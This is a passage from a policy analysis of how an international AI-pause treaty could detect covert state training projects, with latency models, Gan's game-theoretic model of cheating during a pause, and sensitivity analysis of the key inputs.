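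Inspections are the most direct way to check a suspicion. Inspectors could be stationed permanently at declared sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for AI companies.

The closest precedent for inspecting a suspected hidden site is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. The host may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right. An AI treaty could promise access within days, but the main delay would be the time a government took to decide it was sure enough to request an inspection. If inspectors then found that the site was lawful, the next request would be harder to make.

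Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, an unregistered cluster of more than 16 H100e is itself a breach. Inspectors at a hidden site could therefore prove a breach just by showing that the chips are there, even if the operator had deleted every file.

### Insiders and missing researchers

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find covert projects. Scher and Thiergart think countries could have human intelligence of this kind working in less than a year. Scher's model for rewards is the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to the informant's whole family, because someone who exposes a state's secret project risks far more than a job.

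Detection latency depends on how many people know about the project. Suppose 500 people know, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it in a way that a foreign government believes. The detection rate is then about 0.5 a year, and the average wait is two years. With 50 people, the average wait is 20 years. The 0.1% is invented, and a state that chooses its staff for their loyalty could make the real chance much lower.

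Large clusters need many technicians in addition to researchers. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 500,000 would have about 240 interruptions a day. Technicians have to do many common repairs by hand, such as reseating or cleaning a cable connection. A covert project that automated its research would have no scientists who could inform on it, but it would still have technicians who could.

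Interviews could put pressure on the same people. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors already have the right to question staff. But people lie, and lie detectors don't solve this. The CIA and the National Security Agency give all their staff polygraph tests, although scientists have never established that these are reliable for screening. Informants can also be mistaken or hope for a reward. An interview can show inspectors where to look next, but few governments would act on one alone.

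Investigators could also notice when experts disappear from public life. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people with skills relevant to frontier AI. Suppose investigators follow 20,000 people, and each year 5% of them stop publishing or change jobs for ordinary reasons, producing 1,000 false leads. A covert project that recruited 100 of the 20,000 would add only 10% to that total, although a group of specialists who all moved to the same remote town would stand out. Intelligence agencies can already do some of this tracking, but there is no international register of AI researchers.

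Tracking also becomes less useful as AI takes over the research, and it misses small experiments. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

### Training spread over many small sites

A covert project might avoid large buildings by dividing its training among many small sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids this, but sites below the 16-H100e limit do not have to register. If inspectors found one of these sites, the owner could deny that it was part of a larger project.

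The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs the team that drafted the treaty, proposes an amendment in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The amendment would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, and the developer needs five times as many sites.

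The project would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI concludes that such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. This is plausible, but it depends on whether finding one site exposes the others. Suppose there are 20,000 sites, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being discovered per year. Inspectors would find two a year on average and would have an 86% chance of finding at least one in a given year. But if they could connect a site to the rest of the network only one time in ten, they would expose the project at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years. MIRI hopes that inspecting a single site would reveal these connections, but acknowledges that the operator can make them hard to trace.

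### Days for declared sites, years for hidden ones

The times in this table are rough judgements, except for the power meters, which have at least been through a simulation.

| Channel | Size at which it works | Time to a first alarm | Likely cause of a false alarm | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of existing chips | About three times the audit's standard deviation | Many months | Stored, broken or misrecorded chips | Partial records only |
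| Tracking of new chips | A single shipment | Weeks | Late deliveries, clerical errors | No |
| Satellites | About 10,000 H100e, or more if concealed | Months during construction; later, years or never | Other industrial buildings | Yes |
| Electricity records | About 10,000 H100e | Months to years | Mines, mills, hospitals | Where utilities cooperate |
| Power meters at declared sites | A large synchronised training run | Hours to a day | Other regular workloads | In simulation |
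| Challenge inspections | Any size, given an address | Days after the request | A mistaken tip | Only as a precedent in other treaties |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Depends on how many people know | Months to years, or never | Errors, grudges, false tips | Could start within a year |
| Tracking of researchers | Perhaps dozens of experts | Months to years | Ordinary career changes | In part |

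When a meter detects a suspicious periodic signal, inspectors still have to ask the operator for an explanation and examine the records before they have a finding on which a government will act. This might take days or weeks at a declared site, where they already have access. For a hidden site it could take years, as it did for the al-Kibar reactor and the 9M729 missile.

A cheater can choose where to cheat, and good monitoring of declared sites makes hidden ones more attractive. An average detection latency across all channels would therefore be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that inspectors who cannot find hidden sites monitor only the chips the cheater chooses to show them.

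This problem grows as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, a training run that needs 100,000 H100e today will need only about 3,700 in three years, too few for satellites to detect reliably. Chip tracking is less affected because it follows each chip, whatever the size of the site.

### How to combine the channels

Some channels work best in sequence, so their delays add up. For example, an audit finds missing chips, which justifies searching electricity records for possible buildings, and inspectors then ask to visit one. If the audit takes six months, the search a year and the request for access three months, detection takes 21 months.

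Other channels operate at the same time, and any of them might catch the project first. If four independent channels each have a 30% chance of noticing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7^4 = 76%.

Over five years, the chance that all four miss it is only 0.08%.

These figures are too optimistic because the channels tend to fail together. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless, so that each channel has a 55% chance of detecting them in a given year, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. Each channel's average is still 30%, but the chance that at least one channel detects a project in the first year falls to 57%. The chance that all four miss it for five years rises to 18%, more than 200 times the figure calculated by assuming the channels are independent.

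A state that hides its training can defeat several of the six layers at once, although Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent". A state with loyal staff defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and a site that inspectors don't know about has neither a power meter nor a network tap. The description is fair in engineering terms, since a flaw in a chip's security features doesn't weaken a whistleblower programme.

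Adding channels also adds false alarms. If the four channels are independent and each gives a false alarm in 5% of years, at least one will do so in 19% of years. A government could wait until two channels agree, which would cut false alarms to 1.4% of years, but the chance of noticing a real project in a given year would then fall from 76% to 35%.

A simulation can allow for shared failures by assuming that some projects never come to light. Let u be the share of these projects and λ the yearly detection rate for the rest. The chance of a finding within t years is then

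(1 − u) × (1 − e^(−λt)).

For a large hidden project under a treaty with all these checks, the annual detection rate λ might be 0.3, about twice the historical rate, and the share of projects that are never found, u, might be 20%. Neither value comes from data. Together they give a 21% chance of detection within one year, 62% within five and 76% within ten. The historical rate alone gives 13%, 51% and 76%. The extra checks therefore help mostly in the early years, and by year ten the projects that are never found cancel the gain.

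Forbidden training in a declared data centre needs a separate distribution for detection latency. If the simulated meter results hold in practice, 87% of even the best-disguised runs would trigger an alarm within a day, and detecting most of the rest would depend on other checks.

### Can rivals see enough to deter each other?

Some strategists hope that rivals can deter a state from seeking AI dominance even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat works only if rivals can detect the project early enough to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can, because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and disrupt.

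*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) disagrees, partly because rivals would watch chips and data centres, which are unreliable measures of progress. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which owed much of its success to better algorithms, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold also argues that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that intelligence agencies would struggle to follow work scattered across many laboratories. Spying for early warning may also raise tensions, because a state can steal what it finds.

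Both false alarms and missed detections could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence, and attacks. In another, it misses a powerful new model design and never responds.

Others share these doubts. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether a great power would recognise the critical threshold before its rival crossed it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them, and doubts that sabotage would stop progress.

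In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That is probably true once a state has seen the threat, but Arnold doubts that the state would see it in time.

A treaty that requires every large cluster to be registered makes the observer's task easier, because the observer only has to show that an unregistered one exists. In an open race, both sides have huge lawful data centres, and each has to judge how close the other is to superintelligence. Arnold's objection about speed is also weaker against a covert project that is short of chips, unless the project steals a model or finds a much better method. The objection about algorithms still applies.

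Arnold also expects China to have a clearer view of American AI development than the United States has of China's. Security at American laboratories is lax, and an open society is easier to spy on, while Chinese developers work closely with a state that watches its own citizens. If so, China would probably detect an American covert project sooner than the United States would detect a Chinese one of the same size, and an estimate should use a higher detection rate for American projects.

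## Compare the two clocks

If the detection rate is constant, the central test reduces to one formula. Call the rate λ and divide the response window W into many short steps of length h. A covert project escapes detection in any one step with probability 1 − λh, so it gets through all W/h steps with probability (1 − λh)^(W/h). As the steps get shorter, this approaches

chance of an unanswered lead = e^(−λW), where W = T − R.

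A lead is unanswered if the project reaches it before the compliant side has found the project and made a countermeasure work. Suppose the detection rate is 0.2 a year, between the historical one-seventh and the 0.3 assumed for a treaty with AI-specific checks, and the response takes six months, as it did at al-Kibar.

| Time to lead | Response window | Chance of an unanswered lead |
|---|---|---|
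| 14 years | 13.5 years | 7% |
| 5 years | 4.5 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 90% |

The same inspectors would stop 93% of the slowest projects and 10% of the fastest. If the time to lead is shorter than the response delay, the project gains the lead even if inspectors find it on the first day.

The chance of an unanswered lead averages 33% across the 18 combinations of inputs worked out earlier. Calculating the chance from their average time to lead, about 15 years, would give only 6%. The seven combinations in which the project finishes within five years account for four-fifths of that 33%.

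If the detection rate starts low and rises as a project grows, these figures understate how hard it is to stop fast projects. The sum of the yearly rates over the window then replaces λW. With a rate of 0.1 for the first five years and 0.3 after that, the chance for a five-year project rises from 41% to 64%, while for a 14-year project it falls from 7% to 5%. Projects that are never detected raise the chance most when the time to lead is long. If 20% of projects are never detected, the 14-year figure rises from 7% to 25%, but the one-year figure rises only from 90% to 92%.

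One defender of the Plan A scenario reported in an online discussion that the team's best guess was a roughly 10% chance that a covert project would develop AI that outperforms top experts before 2040 without being detected. The 10% also accounts for the chance that the project is too slow to finish by then, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7%.

### A rival that restarts its whole programme

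Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a much faster kind of cheating. Two countries have agreed to pause. The one ahead (the leader) complies, while the other (the follower) secretly resumes its national programme at full speed. The follower's time to lead ends when it reaches the leader's halted frontier.

Capability in the model is an index. It starts at 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would cover this distance in 18 months at full speed. The follower advances by its own research and by diffusion from the leader. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. Once the leader stops, a gap of size G therefore shrinks at the speed

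a + δG.

If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero and solving for t gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio u compares the speed of diffusion with the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

Catching up takes longer than the original lag because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. While the leader was still moving, a follower that kept pace advanced at a + δG₀, so it was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months behind. Gan sets this lag at six months and the catch-up time at 12. Together, these figures require u to be about 3.9, which means diffusion accounted for about 80% of the follower's progress. The follower then closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs more than eight for the second half.

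The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are based on the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China, which relies heavily on American models and algorithms, would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These are the forecasters' judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag would imply that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

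### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The pause in this model stops research but lets both countries keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months, which at Gan's research elasticity of 0.5 doubles the pace of a given programme's research every year. The capability gap stays the same while both sides comply, but a follower that waits before cheating has more chips when it starts.

In the full model, where research also speeds up as AI improves, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. In the simple formula, the fall comes from the follower's own research, which is twice as fast after a year. This lowers u from 3.9 to about 1.95 and the catch-up time to about 8.2 months. Another year lowers the catch-up time to about 5.1 months. Diffusion doesn't get any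 faster, so doubling the pace of research cuts the catch-up time by less than half.

An inspection standard that is good enough at first can therefore become too slow, even if nobody has broken the agreement. Suppose inspectors reliably detect cheating within ten months. That is soon enough if the follower cheats from the start, but a follower that begins a year later could catch up before it is detected. Plan A's full pause lasts five years. If chips kept doubling every six months for that long, the catch-up time would fall to about one month.

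The window shrinks because chips accumulate, so a treaty that froze the stock of chips would prevent this. Gan also suggests tightening the detection standard over time or scheduling an earlier restart. A restart date limits the leader's exposure, because the leader resumes work then whether or not it has discovered anything. If it is still ahead, it will stay ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research.

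### Why near-equals have less time

A follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches the leader. One that relies on its own research doesn't. Gan keeps the six-month lag and gives the follower more research capacity of its own, with correspondingly less diffusion:

| Follower's own research, compared with the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after two years |
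|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 71% | none | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 100% (equal compute) | none | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

The follower with equal compute closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months because both countries have more chips now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

The first row, the main calibration, may be too slow for China. It assumes 13% of the leader's research pace, which a country could reach with less than 2% of the leader's compute at an elasticity of 0.5. The earlier rough comparison of chip stocks put Chinese developers at about 40% of the leader's pace, close to the second row, which suggests that the window at the start of a pause could be nearer to eight months than 12.

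If countries are equally capable, one that cheats is ahead as soon as it makes any progress. The length of the window then depends on how big a lead has to be before it is decisive. If a cheating country needs as much progress as the leader would make in its first 12 months at full speed, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause, 7 months after one year and 3.9 months after two.

### Deterring a cheat and stopping one

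The response window also affects whether a government would want to cheat. Gan values each outcome for a country, in arbitrary units, at 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. If the compliant country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, so both countries are racing and the cheater gets 1.0.

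If q is the chance of a timely finding, the expected value of cheating is

1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q).

This equals the 2.5 from compliance when q is 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%. A government that values the outcomes this way and knows the odds has no reason to cheat once its chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, though if it cheats anyway at those odds, it succeeds 68% of the time.

To have a 32% chance of detecting cheating within a 12-month window, inspectors need a detection rate of about 0.38 a year, or an average wait of 31 months. That is a modest standard, but it is nearly twice the rate of 0.2 used above. At 0.2 a year, the chance of a timely finding is 18% and cheating is worth 2.8, so this government would cheat.

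Prevention requires much more. To hold the chance of an unanswered lead below some level β, the detection rate must be at least

ln(1/β) / W.

For a 10% chance and a 12-month window, the rate is 2.3 a year, which is six times the rate needed for deterrence and implies an average wait of about five months.

A treaty that only just deters cheating depends on the other government making roughly this calculation. A leader who wrongly thinks the inspectors are incompetent, or who values victory more, might cheat at odds that would deter someone else. If successful cheating were worth 5 instead of 3.2, for example, deterring it would require a 63% chance of a timely finding. Even if attempts are rare, a rule that lets two out of three succeed seems a weak basis for safety when a single success could be irreversible.

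### When monitoring costs too much

Cooperation with monitoring also has to leave both countries better off than racing. Before monitoring is counted, each gains 1.5 from cooperation (2.5 instead of the 1.0 from racing). In Gan's example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 units for every unit of the monthly detection rate. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 a month, or 0.67 a year.

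| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Yearly detection rate needed to deter | Will both pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.38 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.45 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.53 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.65 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.80 | No |

At month 18.9 in this example, the window is 6.9 months and the required rate reaches the most that the two countries will pay for. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but at least one country would do better by racing than by paying for the inspections. Even in the first month, the most expensive monitoring that both would accept leaves a cheat with a 51% chance of success, so the countries can never afford to prevent cheating.

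The date moves a great deal with the price of monitoring and the time needed to restart. The table gives the last month in which cooperation holds:

| Cost of monitoring | No response delay | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

Month 31.8 is a limit of the model. The pause is due to end at month 36, and from month 31.8 a cheat could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

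The main example assumes no response delay. With the six-month delay used at the start of this comparison, the countries would need a catch-up time of 6.9 + 6 = 12.9 months. They have only 12 months even on the first day, so cooperation would never hold under the example's other assumptions. Six months may be too long for this response, because the leader only has to resume research on chips it already owns, and doesn't have to bomb a building or organise sanctions. But zero is too short for any government that has to debate the response first.

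The threat to restart must also be credible. In the example, a leader that discovers cheating gets 0.6 if it keeps waiting and 1.0 if it restarts and races, assuming that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of the takeoff itself, which takes its risk levels from the AI Futures Project, that risk is 80% for a race that begins at the start of the pause. At 80%, the leader would rather wait, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a later race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Monitoring becomes too expensive at month 10.4, so the agreement works for little more than four months.

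### How far to trust the dates

The values in the game are illustrative, including the cost of monitoring, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival or strategic control. If chips accumulate, a cheat that starts later catches up sooner. This pattern is more reliable than the specific figure of month 18.9. The model doesn't predict cooperation even when it is possible, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium (if each side expects the other to race, neither gains by pausing alone).

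The model also counts the follower as successful once it passes the halted frontier, which is often too early. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower passes the halted frontier after a year, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule with three years of extra chips, covers the remaining distance in 3.6 months, and reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6.

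Gan acknowledges that in this calibration a breakout by the follower would not be decisive if the outcome depended on arriving first. The shrinking window matters if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use a cyberweapon before the leader recovers. It matters more if the follower's own research is faster than the calibration assumes.

Some simplifications make the agreement look more durable than it would be. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and they eventually find every project. If 20% of projects stayed hidden for good, the critical window would rise from 6.9 to about 9.1 months, and cooperation would fail around month 10. The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as chips accumulate, cooperation may end sooner. But repeated renewals could help, because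 a country that expects to benefit from the agreement for many years has more to lose by cheating.

### Months or more than a decade?

Gan's catch-up times are 4 to 12 months, while *Introducing Plan A* expects a covert project to need more than ten years, but the two estimates describe different kinds of cheating. In Gan's model, a country restarts its entire national programme with a growing stock of chips and copies a leader that is six months ahead. In Plan A, the project has only the chips that inspectors failed to find, and it must go well beyond the level of capability at which the agreement began.

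The simple version of Gan's model can connect the two. If China had 18 million H100e and normally used half of them for research, a hidden stock of 500,000 would be one-eighteenth of its research compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, its own research would run 4.2 times slower. The catch-up time would rise from 12 months to only about 22, because most of the catching up would still come from diffusion. Without diffusion, the hidden project would take about ten years to close the same six-month gap. This is close to Plan A's figure partly by luck, since the end points differ, but fewer chips and less copying are enough to lengthen the catch-up time from months to about a decade.

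A real hidden project might do some of each. It could copy its way to the halted frontier within a couple of years, especially if the treaty made research public, and then progress much more slowly once little was left to copy. An estimate that starts or ends with the project at the frontier therefore misses one of these two phases.

The two kinds of cheating also differ in how long they stay secret. A country probably could not hide its whole national programme for 31 months, the average wait for a finding at the deterrence threshold, because most of its chips are in declared data centres, where power meters might raise an alarm within a day. If a finding took a month on average and the response six months, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would have less than a 1% chance of an unanswered lead. If it cheated two years into the pause, however, it could catch up in 5.7 months,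 so a six-month response would be too slow even if inspectors raised the alarm immediately.

To counter a breakout at declared sites, the compliant side therefore needs a fast response and a limit on how many chips accumulate. Better detection helps mainly against hidden projects, which take years to find and years to succeed. *Introducing Plan A* treats the collapse of the agreement as a bigger danger than the hidden chips. The scenario's defender ranked the two risks the same way, giving about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by 2040, compared with the 10% chance that a covert project reaches top-expert AI undetected. A collapse would free both countries to use all their chips at once, and the time to lead would then be closer to Gan's months than to Plan A's decade.

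## Find which inputs dominate the result

An input dominates an estimate if the result is highly sensitive to it and its value is poorly known. The sensitivity can be derived from the formula with algebra, and the uncertainty is the input's plausible range.

### How strongly the formula responds

If nothing leaks in from outside, time to lead is T = M / r^e. Here M is the remaining work, r is the covert project's research compute as a fraction of the reference programme's, and e is the research elasticity. Taking logarithms gives

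ln T = ln M + e × ln(1/r).

Time to lead is proportional to remaining work, so 10% more work takes 10% longer. Compute has a weaker effect. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the hidden chips cuts the time by about 30%, and a project needs four times the chips to finish in half the time.

The elasticity e matters more for smaller projects. Raising it by 0.1 multiplies the time to lead, T, by (1/r)^0.1, which is 1.7 when the ratio r is 1/200 and 1.45 when it is 1/40. Small projects are also sensitive to methods leaking in from outside. When r is 1/200 and e is 0.5, the project's own research runs at 7% of the reference pace, so outside methods arriving at another 7% halve T.

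The chance of an unanswered lead is exp(−λ(T − R)), where λ is the detection rate, T is how long the project takes, and R is the response delay. A given percentage change in T moves this chance most when T equals the average detection latency, 1/λ, which is five years at a rate of 0.2 a year. Inspectors catch most projects that take much longer than this and few that are much shorter, so errors in the inputs matter less in either case.

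### Each input over its plausible range

The base case is Plan A's covert branch, with 500,000 H100e against 100 million, 12 months of remaining work, an elasticity of 0.5 and no leaks. With a detection rate of 0.2 a year and a six-month response, time to lead is 14 years and the chance of an unanswered lead is 7%. Each row of the table changes one input, with the more dangerous value first.

| Input | Range | Time to lead | Change in time | Chance of an unanswered lead |
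|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research elasticity | 0.3 to 0.7 | 4.9 to 41 years | 8.3-fold | 41% to under 0.1% |
| Remaining work | 3 to 24 months | 3.5 to 28 years | 8-fold | 54% to 0.4% |
| Diffusion, as a share of the reference pace | 33% to none | 2.5 to 14 years | 5.7-fold | 67% to 7% |
| Hidden compute | 2.8 million to 200,000 H100e | 6 to 22 years | 3.7-fold | 33% to 1% |
| End point, for a project seven months behind | Passing the halted frontier, or leading it by 12 months | 8 to 22 years | 2.7-fold | 21% to 1% |
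| Reference programme | One laboratory (1/40) or all AI research (1/200) | 6 to 14 years | 2.2-fold | 31% to 7% |
| Average detection latency | 17 to 4 years | 14 years | none | 45% to 3% |
| Response delay | 6 years to 6 months | 14 years | none | 20% to 7% |

The elasticity and the remaining work change the time to lead most, but leaks produce the highest chance of an unanswered lead. The 33% chance assumes that public research runs at half the reference pace. If regulators held it to a tenth of the reference pace, the chance would be 26%.

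Keeping the research secret helps less than slowing it. One person who worked on Plan A guesses that a covert project could use 38% of all public progress if governments publish the research, and 7% if they guard it closely. If research runs at a tenth of the reference pace, the estimate is about nine years with the 38% share and 13 years with the 7% share.

The ranges have different meanings. The range for hidden compute is an 80% interval from the AI Futures Project, the one for detection latency is a 95% interval based on seven old weapons programmes, and those for the elasticity and remaining work are judgements. These differences affect which inputs appear to dominate, because a wide enough range can make any input look important.

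Changing one input while holding the others fixed also makes the ranking depend on the base case. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids this by varying one input while drawing the others from their full ranges. In that model of AI research, the date of 99% automation depends most on how quickly further improvements get harder to find and how quickly AI takes over research tasks, while the other inputs have modest effects. The two main inputs would affect this estimate mostly through remaining work.

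In a small version of the same exercise, using the 18 combinations from the earlier time-to-lead estimates, remaining work has the largest effect on the chance of an unanswered lead, followed by the elasticity and then detection latency. Averaged over the other inputs, that chance falls from 65% to 10% as remaining work rises from three months to 24, from 55% to 13% as the elasticity rises from 0.3 to 0.7, from 59% to 29% as average detection latency falls from 17 years to four, and from 42% to 24% as the ratio changes from 1/40 to 1/200.

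Moderate errors in several inputs can add up to a large error in the result. The chance is 7% in the base case. On its own, cutting remaining work to six months raises it to 27%, an elasticity of 0.4 raises it to 21%, and a stock of a million H100e raises it to 15%. None of these values is extreme, but together they raise the chance to 59% and shorten the time to lead to about three years.

Hidden compute may matter less than the table suggests, because bigger projects are easier to find. Suppose the detection rate rises with the square root of the hidden stock. At an elasticity of 0.5, quadrupling the chips halves the time to lead but doubles the detection rate, so the two effects nearly cancel. Over the 14-fold range of hidden compute, the chance would stay between 6% and 7% instead of running from 1% to 33%. Nobody has measured how steeply the detection rate rises with project size, and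 the link would be weaker for a project that spreads its chips over many small sites.

### What governments can change

Negotiators can't choose the research elasticity, which depends on how AI research works. They don't know how much work remains, but they can influence it by signing earlier. They can reduce the hidden stock with a better opening inventory, slow the leaks by slowing public research, and pay for more inspectors. They have the most control over the response delay, since they can agree on a response before anyone cheats.

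The next table applies some of these measures to three projects. It uses an elasticity of 0.5, the same detection rate of 0.2 and the same six-month response.

| Measure | Chance if time to lead is 14 years | 5 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 41% | 90% |
| Respond in one month instead of six | 6% | 37% | 83% |
| Halve the hidden chips | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Double the detection rate | 0.5% | 17% | 82% |
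| Sign while twice as much work remains | 0.4% | 15% | 74% |
| All four | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 33% |

In every column, signing earlier does slightly better than doubling the detection rate. Doubling the remaining work doubles the time to lead but doesn't change the response delay, so the response window more than doubles. Against the one-year project, even all four measures together leave a one in three chance of failure. The easiest way to deal with such a project is to prevent it from moving that fast, by signing before AI does most of the research and by denying the project access to models and methods.

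Detection is much easier to improve at declared sites, where inspectors could install power meters like those Kimpson and colleagues simulated. The five-year average latency used here is for a hidden site.

### Why a full national programme gives a different ranking

In Gan's main example, where either country could secretly restart its whole programme, cooperation holds until month 18.9. The table shows how far that date moves when one assumption changes.

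| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The follower gets 41% of its progress from diffusion instead of 81%, and the rest from its own research | 2.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of strategic control in an open race instead of 50% | 2.9 |
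| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The countries are equals, and a lead of 9 months is decisive | 5.7 |
| The countries are equals, and a lead of 18 months is decisive | 22.8 |

When Gan varies five inputs one at a time, the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring change the date most. Gan separately examines the rivals' similarity, their prospects in a race and the choice of end point, which can matter just as much.

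The length of the takeoff, the leader's full-speed run through Gan's capability scale, hardly affects the result. Remaining work ranks near the top for the hidden project, but it matters little here because Gan's follower only has to reach the frontier where the leader stopped. Gan also refits the model to the longer takeoff so that the follower still starts six months behind and still needs 12 months to catch up, which removes much of the effect a longer takeoff might have had.

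If a hidden project must go beyond the frontier, uncertainty about takeoff directly makes the time to lead uncertain. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. If the longest of these is right, the upper end of the first table's range for remaining work is far too low.

The elasticity matters much less to a full programme than to the hidden project. If China used all of its roughly 18 million H100e against a reference programme with 100 million, raising the elasticity by 0.1 would lengthen the time to lead by 19%, compared with 70% for the hidden project. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 would double the full programme's time to lead, compared with an eightfold increase for the hidden project.

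Diffusion matters to both, but in different ways. In Gan's simple formula, cutting the follower's own research by a small percentage lengthens the catch-up time by that percentage of the follower's original lag, while the same cut in diffusion lengthens it by that percentage of the catch-up time minus the lag. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

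Gan also tries larger cuts in the full model. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. These figures don't show that diffusion is the best target, because the cuts differ in size and Gan doesn't model what each would cost.

For a full programme, the response delay ranks near the top instead of at the bottom. With the one-month average latency and six-month response used earlier, a follower that cheats one year into the pause has a 7% chance of an unanswered lead. The chance rises to 33% if it cheats after 18 months and 100% if it cheats after two years. A two-month response would reduce the two-year chance to 2%.

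Automating research changes the ranking again for the hidden project. Once AI does the research, the elasticity may approach 1, and the 14-fold range of hidden compute would then change the time to lead 14-fold. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a reason to expect chips to matter more. He shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the *generation time*, the time taken by one cycle of AI helping to build better AI, shrinks rapidly towards zero.

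A large programme can shorten the loop by putting more chips on each training run. The hidden project needs about six months for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, even with all its chips. If each generation required a run of that size, five generations would take at least two and a half years, however good the project's AI researchers were. Better methods could shrink the runs, but until they did, the project couldn't accelerate as the reference programme would.

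### The measurements worth paying for

If researchers could narrow the elasticity to between 0.45 and 0.55, its effect on the hidden project's time to lead would fall from eightfold to 1.7-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving teams inside a laboratory random amounts of staff and compute, then comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials too. Such trials would be expensive. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both.

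The answers wouldn't have to be precise. Doubling compute speeds up research by 23% if the elasticity is 0.3, by 41% if it is 0.5 and by 62% if it is 0.7, and a good manager might be able to tell these apart. But a covert project with a 200th of the reference programme's compute is more than seven halvings below it, and the elasticity may not stay constant over that range.

Spending records can also be used to estimate the elasticity of research effort to each input, because the elasticity equals the input's share of spending if a laboratory divides its budget efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If all the rest had gone on compute, the elasticity to compute would be about 0.67, or less after allowing for duplicated work. There are no public data on how much laboratories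 spend on running AI researchers, and old figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

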